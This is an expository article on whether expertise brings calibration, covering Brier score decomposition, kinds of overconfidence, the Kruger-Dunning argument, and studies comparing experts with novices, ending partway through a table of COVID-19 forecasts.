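# Does expertise bring calibration? Evidence from human experts, institutions and AI systems

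## What competence and calibration are, and how each is measured

People who know a subject well usually get more answers right than people who do not. Whether they also know how often they are right is a separate question. Meteorologists began studying it when they started attaching probabilities to their forecasts. Psychologists later studied it with quizzes and laboratory tasks, and researchers now study it in AI systems.

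Competence, in this field, is how much a person, institution or AI system knows or can do in a domain. Researchers measure it by accuracy, the share of questions answered or events predicted correctly. A job title or long experience may accompany competence but is not a measure of it.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, give the example of a forecaster who states a 70% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on exactly 700 of them. One wet day after a 10% forecast doesn't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts.

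Miscalibration can lead to bad decisions even when the underlying knowledge is sound. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a doctor choosing between two treatments. One is better if the chance of a certain condition is at least 40%, and the other is better if the chance is lower. A doctor who says 45% but should have said 35% picks the wrong treatment.

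### Reading a calibration curve

Researchers usually show calibration as a curve. They collect many probability judgments on questions with known answers and group similar ones together, such as all those from 60% to 69%. For each group, they plot the share of statements that were true (vertical axis) against the average probability stated (horizontal axis). Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. If only 70% of the statements given 80% are true, the point lies below the diagonal and the person is overconfident, meaning that their stated confidence exceeds their accuracy. If 95% of them are true, the point lies above the diagonal and the person is underconfident.

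That reading holds for the most common kind of quiz, in which people pick one of two answers and then say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. Weather forecasts use the whole scale from 0% to 100%. On that scale, a forecaster who is too sure in both directions has a curve that is too flat. It lies below the diagonal on the right, because events called likely happen less often than forecast, and above it on the left, because events called unlikely happen more often than forecast. A curve that lies entirely below the diagonal means that the forecaster overestimates the chance of rain, which is a bias toward one outcome and isn't necessarily overconfidence.

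Calibration curves also need a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagined someone who says 20% where 35% would be right, and 80% where 70% would be right. In their preliminary simulations, this person could look perfectly calibrated up to half the time on a test of 100 questions. Researchers therefore tend to pool many people's answers into one curve, which makes the estimate more stable but can hide large differences between individuals.

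### The Brier score

A forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative. If it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

One number takes in both qualities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all forecasts:

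Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Many later studies of yes-or-no events count only one of the two, which halves every score.

Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30 and reporting 50% gives 0.25. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so forecasters would do better by exaggerating. In general, if the true probability is q and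 the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q.

A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when they report their true belief. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0% for something that then occurs therefore gets an infinite penalty. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The choice matters a little because two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

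### One hundred events and four forecasters

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower figure is better, despite the name. It is the average squared difference between each probability the forecaster uses and the share of those events that happened, with more weight on probabilities used more often. Resolution measures discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the share of events that happened at each stated probability and the share that happened overall, called the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events.

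In a hypothetical example, four forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 yes-or-no events, 50 of which happen. A has no idea which events will happen and says 50% every time. B sorts the events into 50 likely ones, of which 40 happen, and 50 unlikely ones, of which 10 happen, but says 100% for every event in the first group and 0% for every event in the second. C sorts the events exactly as B does but says 80% and 20%. D says 100% and 0% like B but sorts less well, with 35 of the likely events happening and 15 of the unlikely ones.

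| Forecaster | Says | Share that happened | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| D | 100% / 0% | 70% / 30% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

In B's row, 20 of the 100 forecasts are wrong and each adds a full point, so the average is 0.20. Both of B's stated probabilities differ from the observed shares by 20 percentage points, which gives 0.2² = 0.04. Both observed shares are 30 points from the base rate of 50%, which gives 0.3² = 0.09.

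B and C know the same things, and their scores differ only because of calibration. D calls 70 events in 100 correctly and knows far more than A, but still scores worse. This happens to real people. When Yates and colleagues gave general-knowledge quizzes to groups in China, Japan and the United States, between 23% and 36% of each group scored no better than someone who guesses at random and always says 50%.

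Recalibration could improve D's score without D learning anything new. It adjusts stated probabilities afterwards, using a rule learned from the forecaster's past record. D's 100% becomes 70% and D's 0% becomes 30%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.21, better than A's. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that Murphy's reliability and resolution terms are differences between such scores. Reliability is how much recalibration would improve a forecaster's score (B's score minus C's, 0.04). Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than always stating the base rate (A's score minus C's, 0.09).

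No comparable correction can improve A's forecasts, because they contain no sorting. Zhu and Ebert write in a note on checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but can never improve resolution. Foster and Hart (2022) prove in *Calibeating* that the correction doesn't require hindsight. A forecaster can replace each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecast was the same, and in the long run this removes all the error due to miscalibration, whatever the weather.

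### What each measure can and cannot settle

Good calibration is not evidence of competence. Forecaster A already shows this, but A happens to know the base rate. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a partly random procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts of any sequence of events, even for someone who knows nothing about what produces it. Foster and Hart build on this result and conclude that the Brier score is a better test of an expert than calibration. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) likewise warns that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformed procedure.

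Some writers make the reverse mistake of treating the Brier score as a measure of calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists it as one and treats a low score as a sign of good calibration. But A and C are both perfectly calibrated, and one scores 0.25 and the other 0.16. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, counts this among five common misreadings in medical research. Another is comparing scores across different sets of events. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.09 on average for an event with a true probability of 10%, and 0.25 for one with a true probability of 50%. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064, while flawless probabilities for who smokes had a median of 0.168. So when experts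 and novices answer different questions, comparing their Brier scores is a poor way to judge who is better.

Forecasters can be compared fairly when they predict the same events. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that if two forecasters then have equal Brier scores, neither can be better on both calibration and discrimination. In a study by Yates and colleagues, Chinese participants discriminated better than Americans, but the Americans were better calibrated, and the two groups performed about equally well overall.

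The decomposition requires forecasts that fall into a small number of groups, so researchers often have to round them. It also requires a meaningful base rate, such as the share of rainy days. The share of quiz questions whose answer is "(a)" isn't meaningful, because it depends on how the quiz writer ordered the answers.

Quizzes usually avoid this by scoring a different event, namely whether the chosen answer is correct. In that form, B is 100% confident every time and right 80% of the time, so B is overconfident by 20 percentage points. D is overconfident by 30 points, and A and C are not overconfident. The Brier scores stay the same, but their components change. B's uncertainty term falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and resolution falls to zero because B now states only one level of confidence. The uncertainty term now reflects the knowledge that resolution captured before, and Lichtenstein and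 colleagues suggest that "knowledge" would be a better name for that term in this format. Two studies that differ only in how they ask the question can therefore report quite different discrimination for the same person.

### Ranges and hit rates

When a question has a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, next year's inflation or the cost of a bridge, researchers ask for a range that the person is, say, 90% sure contains the true value. The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value, and for 90% ranges it should be 90%. Some older studies report the share of misses instead. They ask for a low value that the truth has a 1% chance of falling below and a high value that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. Lichtenstein and colleagues call the share of true values that fall outside these limits the surprise index, which is 2% for a well-calibrated person.

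Like a calibration curve, a hit rate can be perfect even when the answers are uninformative. Someone who gives nine extremely wide ranges and one that is certain to miss will have a hit rate of exactly 90%. Ranges should therefore also be judged by their width, just as probabilities are judged by discrimination. Among people with the right hit rate, the one with the narrowest ranges knows the most. There are proper scoring rules for numerical estimates too. The continuous ranked probability score, popular in meteorology, applies to a full probability distribution over the possible values and in effect adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will it be below x?"

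### Three kinds of overconfidence

Ranges that are too narrow are a sign of overprecision, or excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. "Overconfidence" has at least two other meanings in the literature. Moore and Healy distinguish them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), using the example of a ten-question quiz.

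A student who thinks she got five answers right, but got three, has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has ranked herself too high, which Moore and Healy call overplacement. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the students as a group are too certain, even though those 20 did better than they thought.

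Overestimation and overplacement can move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet rank themselves below others. A survey showing that most drivers think they are better than the median driver is therefore no evidence of whether drivers' probabilities can be trusted. One test is also not enough to conclude that someone is generally overconfident. Li (2024), at the University of California, Berkeley, found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks, and that different measures of precision agreed less than they should if they all measured the same thing.

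The standard quiz cannot fully separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is 95% sure that absinthe is a precious stone makes a single error that counts as both, since they overrate their performance on that question and are too sure of a belief. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask about something like the total score, where a person can be much too sure that they did badly, which is overprecision without overestimation. Moore and Healy estimate that about three quarters of the studies of overestimation used the single-question format. This is less of a problem for measuring calibration, which is the match between confidence and accuracy whatever the cause of a mismatch, than for explaining why a mismatch occurs.

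### Three questions in one

"Does competence predict calibration?" can mean three things, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from studies that answer different ones.

The question can mean whether experts are better calibrated than novices. To find out, a researcher gives doctors and students the same cases, or analysts and laypeople the same forecasting questions, and compares the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy. This is the version that matters to someone deciding whether an expert's "90% sure" deserves more trust than a layperson's.

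The question can also mean whether better experts are better calibrated than weaker ones. Studies of this question include only professionals, and the researcher checks whether the most accurate also have the smallest gaps between confidence and accuracy. A hospital with two specialists who disagree needs this answer, and comparing experts with novices can't provide it. Doctors as a group could be far better calibrated than students even if the most accurate doctors were no better calibrated than their colleagues.

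The question can also be about a single person, such as whether a cardiologist is better calibrated on hearts than on kidneys. The same person answers in both fields, so differences between people in temperament, habits of speech or preference for round numbers don't affect the comparison.

All three versions share a problem, which is that people's calibration can improve as they learn more about a subject, even if they learn nothing about the limits of their knowledge. Someone who always says 100% is off by 40 points where they are right 60% of the time, but by only 5 points where they are right 95% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues tried to remove this effect by testing psychology graduate students on 50 psychology questions and 50 general knowledge questions. The students got 76% right on each set, so any difference in calibration would have had to come from metaknowledge, meaning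 knowledge of what one does and does not know. Experts might have gained metaknowledge by thinking longer about their own field, but the students' calibration did not differ between the two sets.

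## Why skill might or might not bring calibration

The psychology students' result is a little surprising, because there is a good argument that people who know more about a subject should be better at spotting their own mistakes in it.

### The dual burden

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it. You have to know a grammar rule to notice that a sentence breaks it, and if you knew the rule you probably wouldn't have written the sentence. People who lack the knowledge therefore make mistakes and can't see them, which Kruger and Dunning call a "dual burden."

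Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on humor, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Percentile estimates measure overplacement, so the students' score estimates are more relevant here. On a 20-question grammar test, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 12.9 questions correctly on average, but the actual figure was 9.2. The top quarter estimated 16.9 and got 16.4. The weaker students were also worse at grading their classmates' tests.

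The main statistical objection is regression to the mean. Nobody can judge their own rank perfectly, so on average people at the bottom place themselves too high and people at the top too low. Kruger and Dunning reply that regression alone would make both groups equally wrong, but the bottom quarter in their study was nearly four times as far off as the top quarter.

That reply doesn't work if students in general also think they are above average. Suppose every student starts from the 66th percentile and moves up or down by one fifth of the distance their true rank is above or below the median. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, would place themselves at 58.5 on average, which is 46 points too high. The top quarter, whose average rank is 87.5, would place themselves at 73.5, only 14 points too low. In the real humor test, the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 58th percentile,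 also 46 points too high. So much of the famous pattern could appear even if weak students had as much insight into their rank as strong ones.

Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is better evidence. They gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, taught a randomly chosen half how to solve such puzzles, and then asked everyone to mark their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for untrained students. The trained students' estimates of their scores fell from 5.3 to 1.0. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the training was assigned at random.

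But the bottom quarter had solved only 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average, so a student who marked every answer as wrong would have judged about 9.7 of them correctly. The experiment shows that people who learn the right method can see that their old answers were wrong, but it didn't test whether their confidence in new answers would be well calibrated.

The dual burden is also more an argument about discrimination than about calibration. Someone can tell right answers from wrong ones and still give the wrong probabilities, like forecaster B, who said 100% where 80% was right. Kruger and Dunning limit the argument further, to fields where knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. A basketball coach can know how to dunk and also know that they can't. People who know nothing about a task, such as translating Slovenian proverbs, usually realize that too, so overconfidence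 may be worst among people who know a little.

### The forecaster who expects to be calibrated

Probability theory offers another reason to expect calibration. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets they consider fair would guarantee them a loss. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast will always expect to be well calibrated.

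The proof uses the difference between each outcome and its forecast, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, they expect an average outcome of 0.7, so the expected difference is zero. This holds every day, whatever happened before, because each forecast already takes the past into account. Over a long enough run the differences should average out to zero, so the forecaster is certain that it will eventually have rained on 70% of the days given a 70% forecast. The theorem also covers any other selection of days made before the outcomes are known, such as all days that follow a wet day.

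This certainty exists only within the forecaster's own beliefs. Joseph Kadane, in a published comment on the paper, imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, but they will prove wrong within days. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent set of beliefs is calibrated in every possible world. For any coherent forecaster, there could be a world in which the chance of rain is 80% whenever they say 30%, and 30% whenever they say 70%. Foster and Vohra's procedure avoids this problem by making its forecasts partly random.

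Coherence can even get in the way of calibration. Suppose that each day a forecaster gives a temperature they think the actual one is equally likely to be above or below, and 80% of days turn out warmer. A friend would suggest shifting the forecasts upward. But a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, so they have to blame bad luck, however long the record. Dawid found this hard to accept, and concluded that people should treat their own beliefs like a statistical model, to be revised or replaced when its record is bad, even though doing so is incoherent.

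Dawid also showed when the forecaster's optimism is justified. If the possibilities they take seriously include the process that produces the weather, then under mild conditions their forecasts will approach the true probabilities as evidence comes in. Skill helps forecasters include the right process, since part of knowing a subject is knowing which explanations to consider.

Even so, the forecaster needs a lot of feedback, and a wrong model can produce well-calibrated forecasts. Suppose someone assumes that each day's weather is independent of the last and, after r wet days out of n, forecasts a chance of rain of (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 30 wet days in 98, the forecast is 31%. If the share of wet days settles at a stable value, these forecasts will be well calibrated. But if rain tends to follow rain, they will still be too low after wet days and too high after dry ones.

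The theorem requires feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) note in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without feedback, even a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under an extra condition. People taking a quiz usually get no feedback until the end, if at all.

### Better estimates with the same hit rate

Ranges show most clearly how someone can gain skill without becoming better calibrated. Suppose a person's best estimates miss the truth by a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Around each estimate they give a range that extends a distance w on either side. The range contains the truth whenever the error is smaller than w, so

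Hit rate = 2Φ(w/s) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The hit rate depends only on the ratio of w to s. In this hypothetical example, everyone is trying to give 90% ranges:

| Person | Error (s) | Half-width (w) | w/s | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Expert who halves the width | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Expert who keeps the novice's width | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 77% |
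| Expert who narrows the range even more | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Well-calibrated expert | 5 | 8.2 | 1.64 | 90% |

If an expert's estimates are twice as accurate as a novice's and the expert's ranges are half as wide, the true value will fall outside the expert's ranges as often as the novice's. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) make the same argument in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, and found roughly this pattern in one of their two sets of questions.

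To give good 90% ranges, people need to know how large their own errors tend to be. The novice and the expert whose ranges are half as wide both act as if their errors were about 36% of their real size. Learning more about the subject halved the expert's errors, but the expert's estimate of those errors also halved. The model doesn't predict whether real experts will narrow their ranges by more or less than their errors fall.

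### Being useful or being right

One explanation for such narrow ranges is that people want their answers to be informative. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), suggested that people trade accuracy for informativeness, and tested this by asking participants to rank estimates by preference. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000–$520,000 and $200,000–$800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range includes that price, but many people would still prefer the narrow one.

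If people make this trade, they are less than 90% sure of their "90%" ranges and should say so when asked. McKenzie and colleagues report that when researchers ask people how many of their ranges contain the truth, the answer usually falls between the requested confidence level and the actual hit rate. So the trade-off probably explains some of the gap, but people also overestimate how often they are right.

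Because of the trade-off between precision and accuracy, skill can improve hit rates without any gain in metaknowledge. Someone who knows a lot can often find an answer that is both precise and likely to be right, while someone who knows little has to give up one or the other. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to be. They often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, especially when they knew little. When "don't know" was an option, people could avoid this dilemma by choosing it. Studies that require everyone to give a range may therefore make novices look worse than they would in ordinary life, where they can decline to answer.

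A factory manager who plans around a "90%" range for sales is misled if the range contains actual sales only 45% of the time, whatever the forecaster's motives. The trade-off also can't explain overconfidence on two-choice quizzes, where there is no range to narrow.

### Why hard questions make people look overconfident

On two-choice quizzes, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so it shrinks as accuracy rises even if confidence never changes. Someone who always says they are 80% confident looks overconfident by 20 points if they get 60% of answers right, calibrated if they get 80% right, and underconfident by 15 points if they get 95% right. Large AI models could look less overconfident than small ones for the same reason.

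People adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the questions, but not enough. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, measured this effect with 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. They classed a question as hard if the two numbers were close. Their participants were 12 untrained people, 15 who had earlier practiced with feedback on their calibration, and 8 researchers who had studied calibration or assisted with such studies.

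Accuracy was 58% on the hard questions and 81% on the easy ones. For every ten-point rise in accuracy, confidence rose by about four points among the untrained people and six among the researchers. Overall, the untrained people were overconfident by about six points, while the researchers were underconfident by about seven, apparently because they had overcorrected for a bias they knew about.

A different quiz could have reversed which group looked better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimate that the untrained group would be best calibrated on a quiz where they got about 78% right, and the researchers on one where they got about 58% right. They conclude that any comparison of calibration between groups must take difficulty into account.

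### Noise and trick questions

Random variation in how people report their beliefs can also look like overconfidence, as Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994. Suppose someone believes each of their answers has a 70% chance of being right, and 70% are right, but the probabilities they write down vary randomly between 50% and 90%. They will look overconfident on the answers they mark 90% and underconfident on those they mark 50%, because 70% are correct in both groups.

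This kind of noise flattens the calibration curve without changing average confidence, except near the ends of the scale. A person who has no idea which of two answers is right can't report confidence below 50%, so noise raises average confidence on very hard quizzes.

Noise in people's stated probabilities weakens the case that they are biased, but a doctor who is right only 70% of the time when "90% sure" misleads patients whether the cause is noise or bias. If experts are more consistent than novices, their stated probabilities will be more reliable, which is useful even if they have no special insight into the limits of their knowledge.

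A separate criticism is that many quizzes contain too many trick questions. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues made this argument in 1991, and Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson extended it to the hard-easy effect in 2000. Suppose that the more famous of two American cities is also the larger in 80% of pairs. Someone who always picks the more famous city with 80% confidence is well calibrated across all pairs. But quiz writers like surprising questions and may pick too many exceptions, such as San Jose, which is larger than the more famous Seattle. Specialists are more likely to know the exceptions, so a quiz like this could exaggerate their advantage. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing questions at random from a defined set.

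### Rational people who look overconfident

Dorst (2021) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that rational people can look miscalibrated even without noise or trick questions. A researcher who concludes from a calibration study that people are irrational has to assume that rational people's confidence would have matched how often they were right, and sometimes it wouldn't. For example, a student whose teacher gave her an outdated textbook will be confident and wrong about many things through no fault of her own.

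Luck also matters. Dorst simulated someone who can see exactly how biased any coin is. She bets on the likelier side of each coin and says how confident she is. The coins' biases are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so on average she is 75% confident and right 75% of the time. But her average confidence was 72.7% on tests where she got only 60% right, and 77% on tests where she got 90% right. Her confidence varied less than her scores because she could see how predictable the coins were but couldn't foresee her luck.

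A researcher who ranks people by their scores can therefore find that the worst seem overconfident by 13 points and the best underconfident by 13, even if everyone judges their own chances perfectly. This is another reason to be careful with studies that sort people into quarters and compare their self-assessments on the same test.

Dorst then asked 200 Americans which of two cities was larger, with pairs drawn at random from the 20 largest US cities.

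| Questions | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (under 75% of people correct) | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy (over 75% correct) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

People were overconfident by 12 points overall on randomly drawn questions, so trick questions can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence. Luck can't be the whole explanation either, because only 183 of eight million simulated tests had scores of 51.5% or lower, and the real score on hard questions was even lower. Dorst got much closer to the data by assuming that people's evidence about a topic can be misleading as a whole, like an outdated textbook. But he added that assumption after seeing the results, and says readers should treat the comparison with caution.

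Dorst sorted the questions by how many people got them right, which exaggerates the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this by setting difficulty in advance, and still found the effect. But even a perfectly rational person would probably show some of the effect in their study. Someone who doesn't know the populations of two cities can't tell whether they are nearly equal, so their confidence will tend to be too high when the populations are close and too low when they differ greatly. The hard-easy effect is therefore weak evidence that people are irrational. Overconfidence across a whole set of randomly drawn questions is harder to reconcile with rationality.

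Dorst extends the argument to ranges. Giving a 90% range amounts to being 95% confident that the truth is above the lower limit and 95% confident that it is below the upper one. In his simulations of hard tests, at most 75% of claims held with 95% confidence were true. If each limit fails a quarter of the time, and both can't fail at once, the range misses half the time, which is about what studies find. But this explanation works only if the questions are unusually hard for the people answering. McKenzie and colleagues report that hit rates for 90% ranges typically lie between 30% and 60%. If hard questions were the cause, easier sets should often have produced ranges that were too wide.

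Even if Dorst is right, he has defended people's rationality, not their calibration. He recommends using calibration "for deliberation, not for evaluation", because past scores are a good guide to how wrong someone has been and how to do better. How much to trust an expert's "90% sure" depends on that expert's record.

### How to make a fair comparison

A fair test would compare experts and novices on questions that are equally difficult for them. Researchers could draw questions at random from a specialist field and a more familiar one, then use a separate group of participants to find sets on which experts and novices get about the same share right. If they instead matched the sets afterwards, using answers from the main test, luck in those answers would affect the comparison. Alternatively, researchers could use questions of varying difficulty, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did, plot overconfidence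 against accuracy, and compare the groups at the same level of accuracy.

Researchers could test whether the best experts are better calibrated than their colleagues by measuring skill on half of the questions and calibration on the other half. A lucky guess would then affect only one of the two measures. Asking some questions twice would show how much of the miscalibration is noise.

The study should also report calibration and discrimination separately, since the dual burden argument mainly predicts better discrimination. Matching the groups on accuracy makes this easier. If both get 76% right, the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18 for each, so any difference between their scores must come from calibration or discrimination. For ranges, the study should report the hit rate, average error and average width. Readers would then see that the expert in the table who halved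 the width made better estimates, but that the "90%" ranges contained the true value only 45% of the time.

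## Experts and novices answering the same questions

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the paper *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* They began with tasks that hardly anyone can do. In one experiment, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia and gave the probability that they were right. Only 53% of the judgments were correct, but average confidence was 68%, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. When people predicted whether each of 12 stocks would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time but 65% confident.

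Ignorance alone doesn't explain these results, because people who realized they were guessing could have said 50% every time and been almost perfectly calibrated.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also trained some participants to tell European handwriting from American handwriting. These participants were more accurate and better calibrated than untrained ones. Yates and colleagues reported that participants answering general knowledge questions were 72.4% confident and 63.8% correct on average, and that those who scored worst were especially overconfident. Calibration improved with knowledge until people answered about 80% of questions correctly. Above that level it worsened because people became underconfident.

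People who know more do seem to be better calibrated, up to a point, but a simple rule that involves no insight gives almost the same confidence levels. Under this rule, which untrained people roughly followed in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study, confidence is 78% when accuracy is 78%, and rises or falls by four points for every ten-point rise or fall in accuracy. It gives 68% confidence for the drawings, 66% for the stocks and 72% for the general knowledge questions. The actual figures were 68%, 65% and 72%.

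If people behave this way, learning improves their calibration only by bringing their accuracy closer to their confidence. That would also explain why the psychology graduate students were no better calibrated in their own field than on general knowledge, since they got the same share of questions right in both. But the rule describes only average confidence, so knowledgeable people might still be better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

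### Two groups with different expertise

Experts often differ from novices in more than knowledge: they tend to be older, and they may be more cautious with numbers. McKenzie and colleagues dealt with this by recruiting two groups who were experts on different subjects. In the fall of 2002, 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, gave 90% ranges for the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on 20 questions and novice on the other 20.

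On questions that asked for a percentage, the IT professionals had higher hit rates than the students on both subjects. Experts would therefore have looked better calibrated than novices in a study with only the IT questions, and worse in one with only the university questions, where the students were the experts. Averaging over both subjects removes any general difference between the groups.

Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of Americans who banked online in January 2001 (5%) and the share of the university's students who came from San Diego (24%). The other half asked for quantities, such as the number of personal computers shipped worldwide in 2001 (134 million). McKenzie and colleagues told participants to expect about four misses in 40 and assured them that no question was meant to be tricky.

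| Questions | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' estimates | Experts' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Closer to the truth | Narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Closer to the truth | About as wide |

On the percentage questions, the difference in hit rates was small enough to be due to chance. The experts' ranges were more useful than the novices' because they were narrower and their midpoints were closer to the truth. Narrower ranges lower the hit rate and closer midpoints raise it, and the two effects roughly canceled out, as in the earlier interval model. If errors are normally distributed, as that model assumes, the experts would have needed ranges about 2.8 times as wide as those they gave to reach a 90% hit rate, and the novices about three times as wide.

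On the quantity questions, the experts did have a reliably higher hit rate. Their estimates were again closer to the truth, but they didn't narrow their ranges to match. Most of the difference came from students answering IT questions, who made larger errors than the IT professionals but gave narrower ranges. McKenzie and colleagues think the students struggled with the size of the numbers. The true answers to the IT questions averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions.

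McKenzie and colleagues therefore regard the quantity result as an exception and expect experts and novices usually to have similar hit rates. But they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data. Knowing whether an answer is in the millions or the billions is also part of knowing a field, and many practical estimates, such as costs and sales, are quantities with no upper limit. Experts might therefore have an advantage more often outside the laboratory than they suggest. The advantage in the study was small, however, with the experts' hit rate seven points above the novices' and 47 points short of 90%.

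Professional currency forecasters had no higher hit rates than amateurs either, although their point predictions tended to be better.

McKenzie and colleagues then asked 136 other students to read the percentage questions and predict how the two groups had done. The students expected novices to have a hit rate of 48%, fairly close to the actual 41%. They expected experts to reach 75%, which was 31 points too high. They correctly predicted that experts would give narrower ranges with better midpoints.

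People who ask an expert for a range are therefore likely to get a better estimate than a novice would give, but to trust the range far too much. One reason may be that people can see immediately how narrow a range is, but to learn someone's hit rate they have to collect many ranges and wait for the answers. Experts may overtrust their own ranges in the same way. The students expected other students' ranges to contain the right answer 73% of the time on questions about their own university.

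### Forecasts at the start of a pandemic

Participants could have looked up the answers to McKenzie and colleagues' questions. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked about the future instead. In April 2020 they surveyed 2,086 members of the public and 140 British experts, mostly statisticians and mathematical modelers but also clinicians and epidemiologists. Everyone made four predictions for the end of the year and, for each, gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

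Some members of the public found the instructions hard to follow, so Recchia and colleagues mainly compared the experts with the laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median estimate | Numerate laypeople's median estimate | Experts' hit rate | Numerate laypeople's hit rate | All laypeople's hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
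| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
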